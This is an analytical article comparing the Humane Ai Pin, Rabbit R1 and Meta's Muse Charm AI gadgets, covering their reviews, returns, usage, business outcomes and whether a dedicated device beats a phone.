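| Outcome | Service ended 28 February 2025 | Outlasted the pin, with a major update in September 2025 | On sale since 1 December 2026 |

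### The Ai Pin's reviews

The first reviews of the Ai Pin came out on 11 April 2024, the day Humane began shipping it. Pierce, in *Humane AI Pin review*, described the idea as a simple one, "a phone without a screen", but concluded that "it just doesn't work." The Verge and WIRED both gave the pin 4 out of 10, which on WIRED's scale means that the downsides outweigh the upsides. Engadget called it "the solution to none of technology's problems".

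The harshest review came three days later from Marques Brownlee, a YouTube gadget reviewer with about 18 million subscribers. He titled it "The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now". "For Now" left open the possibility that Humane would improve the pin with updates. Brownlee praised its build quality, but he found that the slow and wrong answers, the heat and the short battery life outweighed it.

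Some people thought Brownlee had gone too far. Daniel Vassallo, a former Amazon engineer, wrote that it was almost unethical for someone with such a large audience to give a new company's product that title. Brownlee replied in a second video that a reviewer's duty is to people deciding whether to buy, and that bad products harm companies more than bad reviews do.

Humane's weak preorders mostly support Brownlee. The company had reached only a tenth of its first-year sales target before any review appeared, so the reviews can't have caused that early shortfall, though they probably put off many later buyers.

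### When returns overtook sales

In August 2024 The Verge published figures from Humane's internal sales data. Humane had shipped about 10,000 pins, and from May to August customers returned more of them than they bought. Customers still had about 8,000 pins in June, but closer to 7,000 by August.

If 10,000 pins reached customers and 7,000 stayed with them, the return rate was about 30%. Other figures in the report suggest a lower rate. Humane had taken back a little over $1 million worth of products, which would be about 1,400 pins at full price, or 14% of those shipped. About 1,000 customers had also cancelled their orders before the pins shipped, and the 10,000 may include some of those orders. The true return rate was probably between 14% and 30%.

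Returns hurt Humane more than they would hurt most companies. Shops can usually refurbish returned phones and sell them at a discount, but according to The Verge, a limitation on T-Mobile's side prevented Humane from assigning a returned pin to a new customer. Humane stored the returned pins and hoped for a fix.

Before refunds and manufacturing costs, sales of the pin and its accessories totaled about $9 million, less than 5% of the more than $200 million that investors had put in. A Humane spokesperson said the report contained inaccuracies, including in the financial data, but didn't give other figures.

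### The sale to HP

Humane began looking for a buyer soon after the reviews. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company wanted between $750 million and $1 billion. On 18 February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million, roughly half of what investors had put into the company.

HP bought Humane's operating system and more than 300 patents and patent applications, and hired much of the staff, including Chaudhri and Bongiorno. They formed a group called HP IQ to work on AI for HP's computers, printers and meeting-room equipment. HP didn't take over the pin, evidently because it didn't think the product was worth having.

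Owners had ten days' notice before the pins stopped connecting to Humane's servers at noon Pacific time on 28 February. This ended calls, messages, AI answers and access to stored photographs and notes. Humane said that some offline functions, such as checking the battery level, would still work.

Humane had a 90-day return period, so it offered refunds only for pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, and owners had to apply by 27 February 2025. Owners who had paid $699 in the spring or bought a pin in October after the price cut got nothing back, though they had kept their pins when others were returning theirs.

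Humane told owners to download their photos, notes and other data before the shutdown, after which it would permanently delete whatever was left. This was better for privacy than passing the data to HP, but anyone who was on holiday for those ten days or missed the email could have lost every picture they had taken with the pin.

*5 Gadgets No One Wanted To Buy (And They Were Right)* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the Humane Ai Pin with Google Stadia, Google Glass, Microsoft's Surface Duo and Apple's Vision Pro as an example of how price, software and weak demand can make a gadget fail. The other four came from some of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money like Humane's can't fully explain such failures.

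### How reviewers received the R1

Rabbit handed out the first R1s at a party in New York on 23 April 2024, twelve days after the Ai Pin's reviews, so reviewers were already doubtful about AI gadgets. A week after the party, Brownlee released a video titled "Rabbit R1: Barely Reviewable". In The Verge, Pierce gave the R1 a score of 3 out of 10, one point lower than he had given the pin. Engadget called it "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything".

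The R1 was much cheaper than the pin and had a proper screen, but reviewers score a product partly against its maker's promises. Rabbit had promised a device that would operate apps, and at launch it could use only four services, unreliably. Brownlee complained that companies were selling unfinished products at full price, then asking buyers to wait for the features they had bought them for.

Lyu more or less admitted this in September 2024, when he said Rabbit had launched the R1 early to get ahead of the big technology companies. That made some sense for a startup that expected Apple or Google to build similar features into phones, but it meant buyers paid to test an unfinished product.

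### How many people used the R1?

That same month, Lyu said Rabbit had sold about 100,000 R1s. At $199 each, those sales would have brought in about $20 million, more than twice Humane's total.

The Verge reported that only about 5,000 people used an R1 every day, or one owner in 20. If that was right, Rabbit had fewer daily users than Humane had remaining owners, despite having sold ten times as many devices. Rabbit disputed the figure, saying that roughly 5,000 people were using an R1 at any given moment, so more people used one over a whole day.

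Rabbit's version is hard to take literally, because 5,000 people using an R1 at every moment would add up to 120,000 hours of use a day. Even spread across all 100,000 owners, that would average more than an hour each on a device meant for short requests. Rabbit may have been counting R1s that were switched on and connected, or quoting a figure from a busy time of day. Either way, the conclusion that daily users were a minority is safer than any exact percentage.

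Low use at least saved Rabbit money. R1 owners pay no subscription, but every question they ask costs Rabbit something for servers and AI models. If all 100,000 owners had used their devices constantly, Rabbit would have had much larger bills and no extra income to pay them.

### Rabbit after 2024

Rabbit survived its reviews, unlike Humane. It spent far less before launch and sold a cheaper product to more people, which gave it time to release the agent features it had promised. In January 2026 it said it was working on a second device, called Project Cyberdeck, a small portable computer for people who write software with AI.

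Rabbit's condition in late 2026 is harder to judge because the company is privately owned and doesn't publish accounts or regular user numbers. Outsiders can't tell how many R1s are still in use or how long it can afford to run the servers. A steady flow of announcements is poor evidence that a startup is secure, since Humane was also announcing new features and partnerships in the months before it sold itself to HP.

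R1 owners who kept using the device have at least had more for their money. Somebody who received one in April 2024 and used it until the September 2025 update got 17 months of service for $199, or less than $12 a month.

### Why returns and daily use matter more than orders

Returns are a much better guide for the next buyer than orders, because they reflect what people thought of a device after trying it rather than what they expected from it.

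The Ai Pin's failure showed in its returns, while the R1's showed mainly in low daily use, because their makers charged differently. The Ai Pin cost $24 a month to keep, so owners who lost interest had a good reason to return it while they could. The R1 had no subscription, and owners who lost interest may not have bothered to send back a $199 gadget.

Even a product that sells out may go unused by some buyers, so sales figures don't measure use. *Meta Connect 2026*, a report from the consumer technology research firm Techsponential, notes that the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a pair of smart glasses with a built-in screen, has been sold out nearly since launch. The report's writer owns a pair, but it has "mostly sat in a drawer after initial testing" because the glasses don't support the writer's prescription.

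Return rates and usage figures can also be misleading. Free returns encourage people to try a device they aren't sure about, so the Charm could have a higher return rate than a similar product that costs money to send back. Companies also choose what counts as a daily user, so someone who presses the button to check the time might count the same as someone who does an hour of useful work. The best evidence would be how many owners still use the device for real tasks after three or six months, but companies rarely publish this figure unless it is good.

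The Charm will face another test in December 2027, when the first owners' free mobile service ends. Owners who pay to continue will show that they find the device useful away from home. Until then, they have no monthly bill and so no need to decide whether to keep the service, and many Charms could end up unused in drawers, as the R1s did.

### Reactions to the Charm in September

The first reactions to the Charm were to its announcement, from people who hadn't used one. Many liked how it looked, and much of the affection was for Jolly, the round-cheeked mascot. Diaz (2026) called the Charm "a curious little thing" in *Muse Charm is the AI Tamagotchi everyone seems to be in love with*.

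Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, was hostile for the same reason. Dellinger compared Jolly to a Labubu, a popular collectable doll, and warned that Meta was using cuteness to "chibi-wash its image" (chibi is a Japanese style of drawing small, adorable characters). Dellinger worried that people would forget how Meta has treated their personal data, and also pointed out that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had spent days posting memes of the mascot. Some of the excitement online therefore came from Meta, and it is difficult to say how much there would have been otherwise.

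Distrust of Meta may not stop people from buying its devices, though. Techsponential reports that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses have risen despite a backlash against wearable cameras. It also reports that Meta was rushing to release the Charm before the end of the year, ahead of a device from OpenAI. Lyu launched the R1 early for a similar reason, but Meta already had a working agent to put in its device.

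In France, Grumiaux (2026) was more cautious in *Après les échecs de Humane et Rabbit, Meta tente à son tour*, calling the Charm a bet that followed two resounding failures in the same market. People writing about the Ai Pin and the R1 two years earlier had no such failures to compare them with.

The Muse app has been far more successful than either startup's software. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported on 22 September that the app was at the top of Apple's App Store, and Dellinger wrote that it had been near the top for weeks. Techsponential took the ranking as a sign that people were willing to give Meta a chance. But the app is free and takes only a few minutes to try, whereas the Charm costs $299. The ranking also measures downloads, so somebody who installed Muse and deleted it a day later counted as much as somebody who kept using it.

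### Coverage since the launch

Most articles published when the Charm went on sale repeated Meta's specifications, which is normal for the first days. TechSpot was among the more sceptical, asking in its introduction what could go wrong with a mascot and "an AI agent that can spend your money".

In *Meta's 'Muse Charm' AI Device • Amazon at the "Open" AI Frontier*, Siegler (2026), who had written about the Ai Pin and the R1 in 2024, thought the Charm looked cute but asked whether people would buy it. A day later, in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, Siegler (2026) placed it in a long line of "quixotic" attempts by Meta to disrupt the iPhone. Siegler calls an early attempt, the HTC First of 2013, a dud. AT&T launched the phone, which was built around Facebook, at $99 with a contract and cut the price to 99 cents about a month later. Siegler also says Meta spent more than $100 billion on virtual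 reality and the metaverse over about a decade.

A price cut that fast is one of the few signs of weak demand that a company can't easily hide. Meta had not cut the Charm's price by 5 December, but the device had been on sale for only four days.

### What have people who used a Charm found?

Very few people had written about using a Charm by then, and none had used one for long. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had one for a week before publishing a review. Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar article called the Charm "fun, useful, and not at all weird" in its headline, which was much warmer than any The Verge gave the Ai Pin or the R1, but the article described a short encounter with somebody else's device. That is enough time to judge the screen or how the device feels in the hand, but not whether the agent gets a booking right or whether the owner will still carry the Charm in February.

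Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) combines an interview with a trial. Its writers spoke to two of Meta's designers, Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, on 30 November, and carried a Charm for the three days until the article came out. They wanted to find out whether it could be useful without access to their data, which is a good question because an agent has much less to offer without email, a calendar or accounts to work with.

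Dye and Sorrentino, who both came from Apple, told Cool Hunting that their studio had turned a 3D-printed experiment into a finished product in less than a year. The studio's first designers started only in February 2026. Such a short development leaves less time to find faults that appear only after months of use, such as a battery that wears out early or a seal that lets in water. Humane worked on the Ai Pin for about five years, however, so a long development doesn't guarantee a good device.

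Meta chose Gurman and Cool Hunting's writers to receive Charms before the public could get one, which is standard practice. Humane and Rabbit also gave reviewers early access and still got terrible reviews, so the practice doesn't guarantee good ones. But customers who pay $299 may be less forgiving than a design magazine's writers, and they will use the Charm in places where Meta would not have demonstrated it.

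No figures for sales, returns or remaining stock had appeared by 5 December.

### The three launches compared

This table shows what people knew about each device before independent tests and once deliveries had begun.

| | Before independent tests | After deliveries began |
|---|---|---|
| Ai Pin | About 10,000 orders in five months, and a place on a list of best inventions | 4 out of 10 from The Verge and WIRED on the first day, "worst product" on the fourth |
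| R1 | 30,000 orders in four days, and praise from Microsoft's chief executive | "Barely reviewable" after a week, 3 out of 10 from The Verge after nine days |
| Muse Charm | Affection for the mascot, and a free app at the top of the App Store | After two days, a few short trials and no sales figures |

Before the tests, the Ai Pin and the R1 received at least as much praise as the Charm. TIME named the Ai Pin one of the best inventions of 2023 about six months before any customer had one. TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, were also investors in Humane. In January 2024, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said that Rabbit's presentation was one of the most impressive since Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone.

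The September enthusiasm for the Charm is therefore weak evidence that the device is good. The app's success is better evidence, but only that Muse is good, and people can use Muse without buying a Charm.

The reviews of the Charm since its launch aren't yet comparable with the first reviews of the Ai Pin, though they may look kinder. The pin's reviewers had used it for days or weeks and tried most of its functions before scoring it, while Ulanoff's article on the Charm is closer to a first impression. The R1 received its most damaging score nine days after Rabbit handed over the first units. The same interval for the Charm would end on 12 December.

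## Why buy a separate device when a phone can run the same assistant?

Most people with a recent smartphone gain little from a Charm, because the phone runs the same agent on better hardware. The Charm's main advantage is that people can start talking to the agent more quickly.

An iPhone 17, Apple's standard model from 2025, has a 6.3-inch screen and a 48-megapixel main camera, compared with 2 inches and 9 megapixels on the Charm. The iPhone also makes calls, works with any major carrier and usually lasts a day on one charge. Someone who carries both has to charge two devices.

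Critics raised the same objection to the Ai Pin and the R1 in 2024. 9to5Mac's *AI hardware is like trying to invent the iPod after the iPhone* argued that both would have been exciting if smartphones didn't exist. The writer loved the original iPod but saw no reason to carry a separate music player once a phone could play nearly any song. The article also quotes YouTube reviewer Dave2D, who jokingly suggested improving the R1 by moving its camera, adding volume buttons and extending the screen, changes that turned it into a phone.

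Siegler thinks that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch can do everything the Charm does, and better. The watch is the closest comparison because it looks similar, though it is slimmer and more capable. In 2025 Apple's cheapest watch with a mobile connection also cost $299, but it needed an iPhone for setup and a paid data plan from the start.

### The R1's software on an ordinary phone

The best evidence that a phone can run the same assistant came from the R1. On 30 April 2024, a week after the first deliveries, Mishaal Rahman reported in Android Authority that the R1 ran on Android and that its whole interface was a single app. Rahman installed a copy of the app on a Pixel 6a, an ordinary Google phone, and used the volume-up key in place of the R1's button. Rahman was able to complete the setup, create a Rabbit account and ask the assistant a question, although the menus filled only a small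 part of the phone's larger screen.

Lyu replied that the R1 was not an Android app. He said Rabbit's operating system and its LAM ran in the cloud, that the R1 used a heavily customised version of Android, and that an unofficial copy of the app couldn't use Rabbit's service. Rahman's copy had used the service, at least briefly. But it lacked some system permissions it would have had on an R1, so parts of it would probably have failed, and Rahman hadn't shown that the phone could order a taxi.

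It is fine to build a gadget on Android, as many television makers do and as Meta does with its Quest headsets. But Lyu's reply supported the critics' case. If the important software was in the cloud, a phone could reach it as well as an R1 could, and Rabbit had chosen not to allow that.

No one needs to repeat Rahman's test on the Charm, because Meta offers the phone app itself.

### Did the first devices meet a real need?

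Tony Fadell, who led iPod development at Apple and worked on the first iPhones, made a broader criticism at MIT Future Fest, a technology festival that ended on 4 October 2026. According to RFID世界网's *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026), a Chinese trade site's account based on TechCrunch's reporting, Fadell showed the audience the R1, the Ai Pin and the Limitless Pendant, a wearable recorder. All three companies had asked for his help, and he had turned them down. He argued that none of the devices met a real need, and that they interested technology enthusiasts but seemed irrelevant to other people's lives.

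Fadell also doubted that people know what to do with an assistant. He said that fewer than 0.01% of people had ever had a personal one, and that he had taken years to learn to trust assistants with his bank and his most sensitive information. Most people have never had a personal assistant, but his figure is probably too low. It would mean about 800,000 people worldwide, and the United States alone employs nearly half a million executive assistants, many of whom work for several managers.

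His criticism fits the Ai Pin, since a phone could already do most of what it did, but it fits recorders less well. Plaud, which makes a card-sized device that records and summarises meetings, said in 2025 that it had sold more than a million of them. Phones can record meetings too, so Plaud's customers evidently saw some value in a separate device for that one job. Note-taking may therefore be a better reason to buy a Charm than Meta's broader promise that owners can ask it for anything.

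Fadell said Apple was the only company he could think of that could earn the necessary trust, though his years there may have influenced his view. He also expects successful agents to run on the owner's device for security. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so it doesn't meet that requirement on either a Charm or a phone.

### Is one press faster than a phone?

Meta advertises the Charm with the line "One press. Then ask for anything." The line implicitly compares pressing the Charm with taking out a phone, unlocking it, finding the Muse app and opening it.

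Phones have shortcuts for opening an assistant. iPhones released since the autumn of 2024 have an Action button on the side, which the owner can set to open an app, and face recognition unlocks the phone when the owner looks at it. On many Android phones, holding the power button starts the default assistant, and the owner can switch to another company's assistant if its app supports this. Like a phone user, the Charm's owner has to take the device out and unlock it, using a fingerprint.

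If the Charm saves three seconds per request, someone who makes 20 requests a day saves a minute a day, or about six hours a year. Someone who makes three requests a day saves less than an hour a year. Charging the Charm and looking for it could easily use up the smaller saving.

These sums may understate the benefit if a dedicated button makes people use Muse for things they would otherwise forget. A person who thinks of an errand while walking to the car might press a button but not bother to open an app. Finding out whether this happens would require records of how owners use the Charm over several months.

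Gurman, who had a Charm before it went on sale, now expects agents to replace many touch-based apps. Hackett (2026), in *I’ll Eat My HomeView If Most People Think of the iPhone as*, quotes his 6 December prediction that unlocking a phone and choosing an app "is going to die out soon". Gurman exempts video, games and other activities that need a screen. Hackett bets in the title that most people won't consider the iPhone a relic in five years. The two views are compatible, because Gurman was urging Apple to redesign the iPhone's software. If Apple does that well, people will be able to talk to agents on the phone they already own, and the Charm's one-press advantage will shrink.

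### Would a Charm owner be less distracted?

Someone who picks up a phone to set a reminder may see a notification and still be scrolling ten minutes later. The Charm has no feed, so setting a reminder on it shouldn't lead to scrolling. Humane made much the same argument for the Ai Pin.

There is decent evidence that using less internet on a phone helps people. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 iPhone users to block mobile internet for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. Average phone use roughly halved, and 91% of participants improved on at least one of three measures: attention, mental health and wellbeing. But many struggled to keep the block on, and only about a quarter did so for at least ten of the 14 days.

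The block was free software, so the experiment supports restricting a phone more than buying a second device. A Charm might make the restriction easier to live with, since its owner could still look up an address or add something to a shopping list, but no one has tested the two together.

The Charm would reduce distraction only if its owner also left the phone alone. They would still need to carry the phone for calls, texts and emergencies, and its notifications would still arrive. Meta also promises "timely suggestions" from Muse, which could become interruptions if they come too often. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on Instagram and Facebook, so it has little reason to want people to spend less time on their phones.

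### Independence from Apple and Google

Zuckerberg has complained about Apple's control of the iPhone for years. In an open letter about AI in July 2024, he described building Meta's services "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms". In January 2025 he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Apple prevents other companies' devices from connecting to an iPhone as easily as its own AirPods do. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta told investors to expect about $10 billion less revenue in 2022 as a result.

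Apple can also change the terms. Its *App Review Guidelines* warn developers that unfamiliar kinds of app "may result in new rules at any time". MacRumors' *Apple Wins Decisive Victory in Musi App Store Removal Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled that Apple's agreement with developers lets it remove any app "with or without cause". Musi, the music player in that case, had tens of millions of downloads. Apple is unlikely to remove an app as popular as Muse, but Meta can't rule it out.

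Independence clearly matters to Meta, but whether it benefits a Charm owner depends on which iPhone functions outside assistants can't use. The middle column below shows the situation at the end of 2025.

| Function | Another company's assistant on an iPhone | Muse on a Charm |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a physical button | Yes, through the Action button | Yes |
| Wakes when the owner says its name | Not from a locked phone, as Siri can | No, the owner presses a button |
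| Reads the text messages on the phone | No | No |
| Taps through other apps on the phone | No | No, it uses websites and connected services |
| Uses the camera while the owner is in another app | Generally no | Has its own camera, which works on request |

In December 2025, Apple began letting iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to another company's voice assistant, an exception to its usual rules prompted by a new Japanese competition law. Android is more permissive than the iPhone because an app can read the screen and press buttons on it if the owner grants a special accessibility permission, though Google restricts how apps in its store may use that permission.

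The Charm avoids few of these limits. Text messages and apps stay on the phone even if the owner also carries a Charm. Restrictions on running in the background already have little effect on Muse, because its long jobs run on Meta's servers.

The Charm mainly gives Meta its own set of sensors, which Fadell considers the reason AI companies want to make hardware. In *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026), he says OpenAI must "recreate the GPS, the microphones, the speakers, the cameras" because Apple won't let it get that information from the phone. He overstates this somewhat, because an iPhone app can use the microphone, camera and location if the owner agrees. Fadell himself described the many permission requests in his MIT talk. He also argues that more information about a person's surroundings produces better answers, which would benefit the owner.

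The restrictions also protect the owner. An iPhone shows a coloured dot when an app uses the camera or microphone, and the owner can withdraw permission in the settings. On a Charm, Meta sets the rules, and its own product would benefit from looser ones. So far Meta has been cautious and lets the cameras take pictures only on request.

Meta still depends partly on Apple and Google, because both of the phone apps needed to set up a Charm come from their app stores.

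### Gadgets that keep the phone

Several companies accept that people will carry a phone, so they sell devices that add to it. These are usually cheaper and simpler than the Charm because the phone provides the connection.

| Device | Price | Main use | Needs a phone nearby | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | $129 | Companionship | Yes | On sale in 2025 |
| Limitless Pendant | $99 at launch | Recording and summarising conversations | Yes | No new customers since December 2025 |
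| Bee | $50, plus $19 a month | Recording, summaries and reminders | Yes | Amazon bought the company in 2025 |
| Meta Glasses | From $299 | Questions, photographs, calls and music | Yes | On sale |
| Muse Charm | $299 | Reaching the Muse agent | Only for setup | On sale |

Friend is a pendant that listens to its wearer's day and sends remarks about it to their phone. It doesn't book or buy anything. The company spent more than $1 million on New York subway ads in 2025, and people defaced many of them with complaints about surveillance and loneliness.

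Bee and Limitless were closer to the Charm's note-taking function. Both recorded conversations through the day and turned them into searchable notes. At its 2025 prices, Bee would have cost $506 over two years, more than a Charm whose owner never pays for mobile data.

Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and immediately stopped selling the Pendant to new customers, as Product Impact Pod's *The Year AI Leaves the Text Box* notes. Limitless waived existing owners' subscription fees and told them it would support them for at least another year, which has now passed.

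Meta bought Limitless, which made a small AI recorder called the Pendant, a year before releasing the Charm, which can record meetings. The purchase isn't known to have led to the Charm. The designers' own account, in Cool Hunting, begins with a 3D-printed experiment in their studio. Limitless's staff may have worked on the note-taking software, Meta's glasses, or something Meta hasn't released.

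Meta's own glasses are probably the Charm's strongest competitor. iClarified's *Meta Launches $299 'Meta Glasses' Powered by Muse Spark AI* (2026) describes a display-free pair that went on sale in 17 countries in June 2026. Like the Charm, they call up Meta's assistant with one press of a button. The wearer has both hands free, the camera points where they are looking, and the answers play beside their ears. For the museum visitor who wants to know about a building, that is more convenient than holding up a Charm.

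The Charm is better for someone who doesn't want to wear glasses or pay extra for prescription lenses. It has a screen, needs no phone once set up, and is easier to put away when a camera would make other people uncomfortable. It also gives access to Muse now. When Meta launched Muse, it promised to bring the agent to the glasses later, which would remove this advantage.

Meta called glasses "the ideal device to experience an all-day AI assistant" when it launched its new pair, and six months later it was selling a different device for the same price.

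### What Meta's size changes

Meta can afford to keep funding the Charm for a long time. Reality Labs, its hardware division, lost about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $44 million a day. At that rate, it loses as much every five days as Humane raised from investors in total.

Meta could also keep the Charm working even if sales were poor, because it already runs Muse's servers for millions of app users and the Charm adds little to the cost. Humane ran its service for a few thousand pins and shut it down when it sold itself to HP.

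But being able to pay for a product doesn't oblige a company to keep it. Meta has dropped a good deal of hardware:

- **Portal**, a screen for video calls at home, went on sale in 2018. Demand rose during the pandemic, but Meta gave up on the product in 2022.
- **A smartwatch with two cameras** never reached the shops. Meta stopped work on it in 2022. Siegler thinks the company knew that no watch of its own could work as well with an iPhone as Apple's does.
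- **The Quest Pro**, a $1,500 headset, came out in October 2022. Meta cut the price to $1,000 within five months and later discontinued it.

When Meta dropped Portal, it said that existing devices would keep working, and its website still has a Portal help centre four years later. Humane gave Ai Pin owners only ten days' notice before switching off the service. The most likely risk for a Charm owner is therefore a slow decline, in which Meta stops making the device and adds new features only to the phone app and the glasses.

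Meta has sometimes persisted after a bad start. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs of Ray-Ban Stories, its first smart glasses, and that fewer than 10% were in active use. Meta released an improved model that autumn and has since sold millions of pairs, but owners of the first model had to pay again to get the better one.

Siegler considers the Charm a signal of Meta's plans and writes that it "really doesn't matter" whether the Charm becomes a hit, because Meta intends to put Muse in many devices. Meta can therefore be patient with the Charm, but it could also drop the device without abandoning the strategy. One of those devices may be a phone, which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, didn't rule out when Gurman asked him in December. If Meta does build a Muse phone, it will have accepted much of the argument against buying a separate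 device.

### Devices from other companies

Other companies are working on AI hardware, but most of it isn't on sale yet. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* lists Microsoft among them.

| Company | Device | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A doughnut-shaped speaker with moving parts | Expected in 2027 |
| Apple | A home device with a screen, and reportedly a pendant | The pendant is unannounced |
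| Nothing | A work device with no new screen | Due in December 2026 |
| Hark | Unspecified hardware for its assistant | In development |

*OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?* (Barr, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the OpenAI speaker is about the size of a hockey puck. A speaker that stays at home doesn't compete for pocket space, so it suffers less from comparison with a phone.

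Apple has the least reason to replace the phone. John Ternus, its new chief executive, used his first keynote in September to describe the perfect AI device, then said it was the iPhone (Popa, 2026, *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone*). At the same event, Apple presented a watch that can record its wearer's conversations (Wright, 2026, *Apple’s Biggest AI Advantage*). The recording feature overlaps with the Charm's note-taking, on a device many people already wear.

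Carl Pei, who runs the London phone maker Nothing, has answered the objection most directly. He says the company's first AI device "couldn't have been an app" (Popa, 2026, *Nothing’s first AI device ships in December as a tool for work*), though buyers can't check that until it ships. Like Meta, the American startup Hark released its assistant before its hardware. The assistant launched free on phones and the web in October (Wong, 2026, *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*), so Hark's users will already have it on their phones when the hardware arrives.
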